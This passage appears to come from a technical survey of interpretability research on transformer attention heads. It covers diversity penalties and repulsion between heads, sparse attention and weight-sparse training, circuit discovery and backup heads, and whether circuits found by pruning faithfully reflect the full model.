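$$\phi(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[-\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}U(\theta_j) + \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big], \qquad \kappa(\theta_j,\theta_i) = e^{-\lVert\theta_j-\theta_i\rVert^2/h}$$

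Here *θ* is a head's parameters, *U* is the training loss, and *κ* measures how close two heads are. The first term lowers the loss, but it makes each head follow its neighbours' gradients as well as its own. The second term pushes the head away from its neighbours, and *α* sets the strength of this push. The researchers choose *h* so that *κ* is 1/*M* at the median distance between heads. With eight equally distant heads, a head's own gradient has a weight of 1 and each other head's gradient has a weight of 1/8. Two identical heads don't push each other apart, so they need small initial differences to separate.

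The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a similarity penalty. For translation, the penalty is Li and colleagues' output penalty. For the classifiers, which are recurrent networks with attention on top, the penalty compares attention weights.

| Task | Ordinary | Penalty | Repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of Yelp reviews (accuracy) | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Age group of Twitter users (accuracy) | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
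| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 83.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 34.4 | 34.9 | 35.2 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.4 |

Repulsion did best on every task, though its lead over the penalty was small on three. On German–English translation, applying repulsion only in the first layer scored 35.1, almost as high as applying it in every layer.

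Models whose heads were farther apart weren't always more accurate. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the most accurate model had an average distance of 1.37 between its heads' outputs, while the model trained with the penalty had 1.61. Repulsion also acts on parameters, and two heads with very different parameters can compute the same function.

An and colleagues also tested repulsion in language model pretraining. They used the small version of ELECTRA, a model with 14 million parameters that learns to detect words another network has replaced. With repulsion in the first layer, its average score on eight language tests rose from 80.0 to 80.3. The whole gain came from a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 56.2 to 59.4. The average of the other seven fell by 0.2.

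No published study appears to have pretrained a large next-token model with a similarity penalty on its heads. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025) reports that a method that includes a similarity penalty reduced hallucinations by 25.6% in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. But this penalty separates parallel streams of computation in the model, not attention heads.

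### When penalties do harm

Penalizing similar attention patterns can help when heads are already very similar. *Analysis of Self-Attention Head Diversity for Conformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) found highly correlated heads in a speech recognition model. A penalty on their attention weights made the heads much less correlated and lowered the word error rate.

*Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention for Learning Supervised Text Representations* (Mehta, Rangwala and Ramakrishnan, 2019) tested two penalties for similarity between heads, one on their attention weights and one on their outputs, in a text classifier built on a recurrent network. Both penalties lowered accuracy on all six datasets. For film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.4% with the penalty on attention weights and to 80.5% with the penalty on outputs.

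The second has the same form as the output penalty that worked best in translation. The difference may be because all heads in this classifier average the same word vectors, without value matrices of their own. The model can't simply flip a head's output, so it has to change the words the head attends to or the word vectors themselves.

Recent work on time series also found a loss of accuracy with a similarity penalty. In *Efficient Neural Controlled Differential Equations via Attentive Kernel Smoothing*, Serov, Kuleshov and Zaytsev (2026) used five attention heads to build smoothed curves from recordings of hand gestures, and tested the penalty on two versions of the model.

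| Model | Highest similarity between two heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.222 | 92.05% |
| Main version with penalty | 0.069 | 87.50% |
| Simpler version | 0.383 | 86.36% |
| Simpler version with penalty | 0.120 | 80.68% |

The penalty made the heads less alike, as intended. Serov and colleagues say accuracy fell because the penalty made some heads attend to uninformative noise to keep them distinct. They report only one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have done less harm. The heads also had some variety without the penalty, because each smoothed the data by a different amount.

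A strong penalty could even make heads identical. In *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence*, Botero, Olney and colleagues (2026) penalise the covariance between heads' attention patterns in a model of radio signals. They warn that too strong a penalty can shrink queries and keys towards zero. All attention scores then become equal, so every head attends evenly to everything. An even pattern has no variation, so its covariance with any other pattern is zero, which fully satisfies the penalty even though the heads no longer select anything.

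As safeguards, Botero and colleagues add a term that rewards uneven attention and apply a function that keeps queries and keys from reaching zero. As printed, this function keeps each number at least about 0.00005 away from zero. Attention would still be almost even with numbers that small, so the function mainly preserves a gradient that lets training recover. They describe the collapse as a risk but report no measurement of it.

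Choosing which heads to separate is also difficult. *Multi-Head Attention Is a Multi-Player Game* (2026) tested a penalty that is strongest for heads with the most influence on each other's learning. The penalty disrupted heads that had taken on complementary roles. Heads can interact strongly because they depend on each other, like the mutually dependent pair in the two-head test, rather than because they overlap.

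### Effects on pruning and robustness

An and colleagues removed heads one at a time from their English–German models. In the ordinary model, most removals made little difference and many improved the translations. With repulsion, far fewer heads could be removed without harm, and removals no longer seemed to improve the translations. By this measure, repulsion made the model harder to prune, but An and colleagues don't report removing several heads together.

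Nicolicioiu, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Features in Vision Transformers for Improved Generalization*, used a penalty that is closer to what heads do. For each head *i* and image patch *n*, they calculate a gradient *g*, which describes how changes to that patch would affect the model's top prediction through that head alone. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos^2\!\left(g_{i,n},\,g_{j,n}\right)$$

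where *N* is the number of patches. Because the cosine is squared, this penalty is lowest at right angles, and heads gain nothing by opposing one another. Flipping a head's output and reversing the change in the output matrix leaves the gradient as it was, so the model can't lower the penalty that way.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In about 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. The robustness test uses images without this link, so a model that relies on the background does badly. The researchers also tried keeping only the head that did best on such images.

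| Heads kept | Penalty | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 96.55% | 83.37% |
| All | Yes | 96.99% | 83.87% |
| One | No | 96.50% | 85.70% |
| One | Yes | 96.99% | 87.96% |

With all heads in use, the penalty's gain of 0.5 points was no larger than the variation between runs. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept only one head, the gain was 2.3 points. They treat this result as an upper bound because they needed labelled images without the link to choose that head.

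On images with the usual backgrounds, one head was enough with or without the penalty. Heads can therefore use different information and still replace one another on familiar images, where the bird and the background both indicate the right answer. Their differences matter when one of those clues becomes misleading. In a second experiment, which used images that combined a digit with a vehicle, most heads trained with the penalty predicted either the digit or the vehicle, but not both.

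Repulsion may also make a model's confidence more reliable. In An and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained with repulsion was less overconfident. A classifier trained with repulsion on Yelp reviews was also less certain when given tweets, for which none of its possible answers was correct.

### What removing pairs would add

An and colleagues' single-head results don't show whether repulsion made heads do different work. If removing either A or B alone raised the loss by 1.0 with repulsion, compared with 0.1 in the original example, the effect of removing both could still indicate any of three relations between the heads.

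| Rise in loss from removing both | Joint minus sum | Relation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | Separate work |
| 3.0 | +1.0 | Each can partly replace the other |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | Each depends on the other |

Researchers could test this by training translation models from the same starting weights, with and without a penalty. The encoder in Li and colleagues' smaller model has 48 heads, which form 1,128 pairs. If the penalty makes heads do different work, the effect of removing both heads in an interchangeable pair should move closer to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. If the penalty only changes the directions of the heads' vectors, the effect of removing both should stay about the same. As with suppressors, they would also have to check that removing one head does more harm once the other is gone.

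Only 168 of those pairs are in the same layer, where the penalties compare heads, but a head's backup may be in another layer. For example, *Copy Suppression* reports that ablating one of GPT-2-small's two Negative Name Mover Heads, in the second-to-last layer, often makes the other, in the last layer, do more of the same work. A penalty within each layer would never compare these two heads, and it might even shift overlap from heads in the same layer to heads in different layers.

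## Can training make circuits smaller and easier to find?

Head gates and diversity penalties act on whole heads, while two newer methods act on the connections inside a model. One closes most of the links through which attention carries information between tokens, and the other holds most weights at zero. Both make circuits much smaller, which makes them easier to find and understand. However, a small circuit can leave out backup heads, so its size doesn't show how redundant the model is.

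### How researchers find a circuit

The usual method is activation patching, a form of ablation that often replaces a component's output with its output on a slightly different prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the effect of a set of components *S* on a prompt *x* as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *M* measures its performance, and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement output.

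In a common test called Greater-Than, the prompt mentions an event that lasted from 1363 to a year beginning with "13", so a sensible ending is 64 or higher. A second prompt starts from 1301. Researchers run the model on both prompts, copy one head's output from the second run into the first, and measure how much the model's preference for valid years falls. They repeat this for every head and rank the heads by the size of the drop. To form the circuit, they keep the top heads, freeze all the others, and add heads until the model recovers, for example, 90% of its original preference.

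The size of a circuit depends on how widely the model spreads the work across heads. A circuit that must account for 90% of an effect needs only one head if that head supplies 90% by itself, but it needs 54 if 60 heads contribute equally. Researchers who want to know how those 54 heads interact have 1,431 pairs to consider. Interchangeable heads may also rank too low to enter the circuit.

A circuit's size also depends on the method used to find it. *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* (2024) describes a method that learns which connections to remove. The method found two circuits that matched a full model's performance with fewer than 0.04% of its connections. A small circuit is therefore evidence about the effect of training only if researchers also use the same method on a comparable model without the special training.

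### Closing links between tokens

An ordinary head gives every token it can read at least a little weight, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a gate that can close a link completely. For token *i* reading from token *j*, the gate and the head's result are

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

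where *σ* is the sigmoid function and *α* is the usual softmax weight.

The gate uses the head's existing queries and keys, so it adds no parameters, and the method can start from a trained model. The gate also makes attention much more selective. GPT-2-small divides the query-key match score by 8 before applying softmax, so scores of 5 and −5 give weights that differ only by a factor of 3.5. The gate, however, is open 99.3% of the time for a score of 5 and 0.7% of the time for a score of −5.

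When a gate closes, the method doesn't scale up the remaining weights, so a head with all its links closed outputs nothing. An ordinary head can't do this, which is why surplus heads added noise in the simple model that Sagitova and colleagues solved.

Training closes as many links as it can without letting the prediction loss rise above a target *τ*:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

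Here *θ* is the model's weights, CE is the loss on the next token, and $\mathbb{E}\,|A_l|$ is the expected number of open links in layer *l*, which is the sum of their gates' probabilities. In practice, training works on a single expression:

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\,\min_\theta\,\Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{CE}-\tau)\Big]$$

*λ* grows when the loss is above the target, so training puts more weight on prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below it, so training closes more links. This method fixes the loss and minimises the number of links, whereas *Sheared LLaMA* fixed the number of heads and minimised the loss.

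Draye and colleagues applied it to GPT-2-small and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens per training text | Original loss | Target loss | Links open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%. The training texts were short because GPT-2-small can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. Draye and colleagues leave open how well the method handles tasks that need dense or long-range attention.

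Text length also affects the percentages. Counting each token's link to itself, a head has 2,080 possible links in a 64-token text and 131,328 in a 512-token text. If the percentages use these totals, the average head has about 5 open links per 64-token text in the sparse GPT-2-small, and about 580 per 512-token text in OLMo-7B, or roughly one per token. So many of the GPT-2-small heads must be idle on any given text, while OLMo's heads are still fairly active.

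### Smaller circuits in the sparse models

In the clearest comparison, the model had to continue a repeated string of letters. The ordinary GPT-2-small needed 61 heads to recover 90% of its preference for the right letter, and the sparse version needed 9.

The gains were smaller on the other tasks. GPT-2-small's tasks were naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and completing Greater-Than prompts. OLMo-7B's were a longer version of the naming task, and filling in an argument's name in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the ordinary models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones, and 5.4 to 97 times as many links.

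Draye and colleagues also traced how features, recognisable concepts in the model's activations, influence one another through attention. When GPT-2-small completes "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" raise the score of "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of this influence, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Analysing the sparse model also took minutes instead of hours, because researchers can skip closed links.

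All five heads read from the same token and write to the same later position. They might carry different information, or they might carry the same information and each contribute part of the effect. Ablating them in pairs would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The first version of the paper takes the results as a sign that much of attention's computation is redundant, but the original models used many of the links that training later closed. Keeping only each head's strongest links, without retraining, made these models' predictions much worse. The sparse GPT-2-small could also reorganise during another 1.2 million training steps, so its circuits are not simply the original ones with unneeded links removed. Sparse and original circuits shared only 40–50% of their most important heads.

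An open link also shows only which position a head reads from, not what information it gets there. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested text classifiers on three tasks and found only a weak relationship between each input word and the model's internal vector at the same position, with or without sparse attention. Tracing features, as Draye and colleagues did for "large", partly solves this problem.

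### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on Python code. After every training step, their method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough.

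Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages spreading one concept over many neurons. Keeping spare heads also has a downside, because every weight in a duplicate head takes a place that another useful weight could have had.

To extract a circuit, Gao and colleagues leave the trained weights alone and learn an on–off switch for each node. A node is much smaller than a head. It can be one neuron, one number in a query, key or value vector, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The search lowers

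$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + c\,k$$

where *k* is the number of nodes switched on and *c* is the price of each. Nodes that are off keep their average value from the pretraining data. The aim is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in a sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model with a similar pretraining loss.

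In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. It therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, where the model predicts the matching mark.

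The researchers used a second circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. To tell whether a list is nested inside another, this circuit uses one head to average a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, not scattered ones. At a fixed model size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best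 ordinary ones. Sparse attention needs far less compute because it starts from a finished model. For OLMo-7B, the training took about two weeks on eight processors.

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

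### What a small circuit can leave out

A circuit is sufficient if it can do the task while everything else is frozen. It is necessary if the model can't do the task without it. Barez and colleagues score the two properties separately:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{everything outside } S \text{ ablated})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{intact model})]}, \qquad \text{Necessity} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[M(S \text{ ablated})]}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(\text{intact model})]}$$

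The interchangeable heads A and B show why one score can't replace the other. A circuit that contains only A is as small as possible and nearly sufficient, with a loss only 0.1 above the full model's, so a search for the smallest circuit is unlikely to add B. But A is barely necessary, because B can do the same job, and ablating A in the full model also raises the loss by only 0.1. GPT-2-small's Name Movers are a real example. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which gives them a necessity score of 0.05.

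Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard, completeness, when they studied that task. A circuit *C* is complete if removing any part *K* of it leaves the circuit and the full model *N* performing about equally well:

$$F(C\setminus K) \approx F(N\setminus K) \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

For the circuit that contains only A, let *K* be A. Removing *K* empties the circuit and raises its loss by 2.0, while the full model's loss rises by 0.1. The gap of 1.9 shows that the circuit left out B.

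Draye and colleagues tested only whether each circuit was sufficient for its task. They kept the circuit and froze the other heads, but did not report removing the circuit to see whether the rest of the model could do the task. Their 9-head circuit for copying letters could therefore have backups among the other 135 heads.

The penalty on open links might not remove such backups. Whether a link opens depends on the text and on the output of earlier heads. If a backup opens its links only after the main head fails, those links are closed in the intact model and add almost nothing to the penalty. The random gates could even make backups more likely, because they sometimes close a main head's link during training, much as dropout on attention weights does.

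Researchers could check this with conditional co-ablation on the naming task, for which they already know GPT-2-small's backup heads. They would need to compare the ordinary and sparse versions with a third version that had the same extra training but no penalty, because further training alone might change the backup heads.

When Gao and colleagues ablated a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model intact, the model did much worse on the task. This is good evidence that the rest of the model contained no complete, independent substitute for the circuit.

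It is weaker evidence against backup heads, because the test removes every step of the circuit at once. For the quotation task, it removes both the neurons that detect the opening mark and the head that copies its type, so a backup head that relied on the same neurons would fail too. To find one, researchers would have to ablate only the original head's nodes and leave the neurons working.

Some redundancy remained in a weight-sparse model. In the bracket-counting circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 wrote almost the same signal to the same place in the residual stream. Setting layer 3's signal to zero raised the pretraining loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of layer 2's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of what layer 3 added there was already available from layer 2. One head in layer 3 also did essentially the same computation as layer 2.

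Gao and colleagues left layer 3 out of their description of the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. The published circuit is therefore easier to understand, but it has fewer parts than the model uses. The two layers share a task, like the copies of a single unit that dropout encourages, and neither is a dormant backup.

### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

A circuit can also be enough to do a task without showing how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

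The replication then tested the search itself with a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model was unlikely to have learned the task in training. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So the search can build a small circuit for a new task by choosing which nodes to freeze.

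In another test, the model had to supply the missing pronoun in sentences such as one in which Leo was at the store and Mia urged "him". The correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name, but pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this shortcut alone. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that used only the shortcut and failed almost completely on sentences with two names of the same gender.

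Normalisation explains part of the problem because it scales up the circuit's remaining output, as it does when researchers ablate a single head. Holding the normalisation fixed led to much larger circuits at the same loss, but they didn't always behave more like the full model.

These results cast doubt on the pruning method, not on weight-sparse training. They leave open whether sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under a stricter search. A comment on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* suggests a search that would ablate many different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, chosen at random or to do the most damage. A circuit then couldn't succeed just because the errors from one set of ablations happen to cancel out.

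### Separate circuits may need more copies

A related goal is modularity, where a model uses separate parts for separate tasks. No published study appears to have trained a language model for modularity and measured how this changed redundancy among its heads.

Modularity could increase redundancy. Suppose two tasks both need a head that copies a name. A single shared head is enough, but a model with fully separate circuits needs one for each task. The two heads would be alike, and one might be able to replace the other.

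The sparse version of GPT-2-small may have done something similar on the Greater-Than task. It needed fewer heads than the ordinary model when Draye and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each prompt, but more when they used one ranking for the whole task. They suggest that the sparse model uses different circuits for different examples of the same task. If so, the model would have several small circuits for the task.

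Counting heads can also be misleading because one head may have several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2-small's heads have multiple unrelated roles. Training could therefore make a circuit smaller by packing more functions into each head, without making any head easier to understand.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a sparse replacement for a model's attention layers out of simpler units, without retraining the model. They found cleaner and more specific versions of known heads, including induction heads. If two ordinary heads share one function but differ in others, comparing these units could show the overlap more clearly than comparing whole heads.
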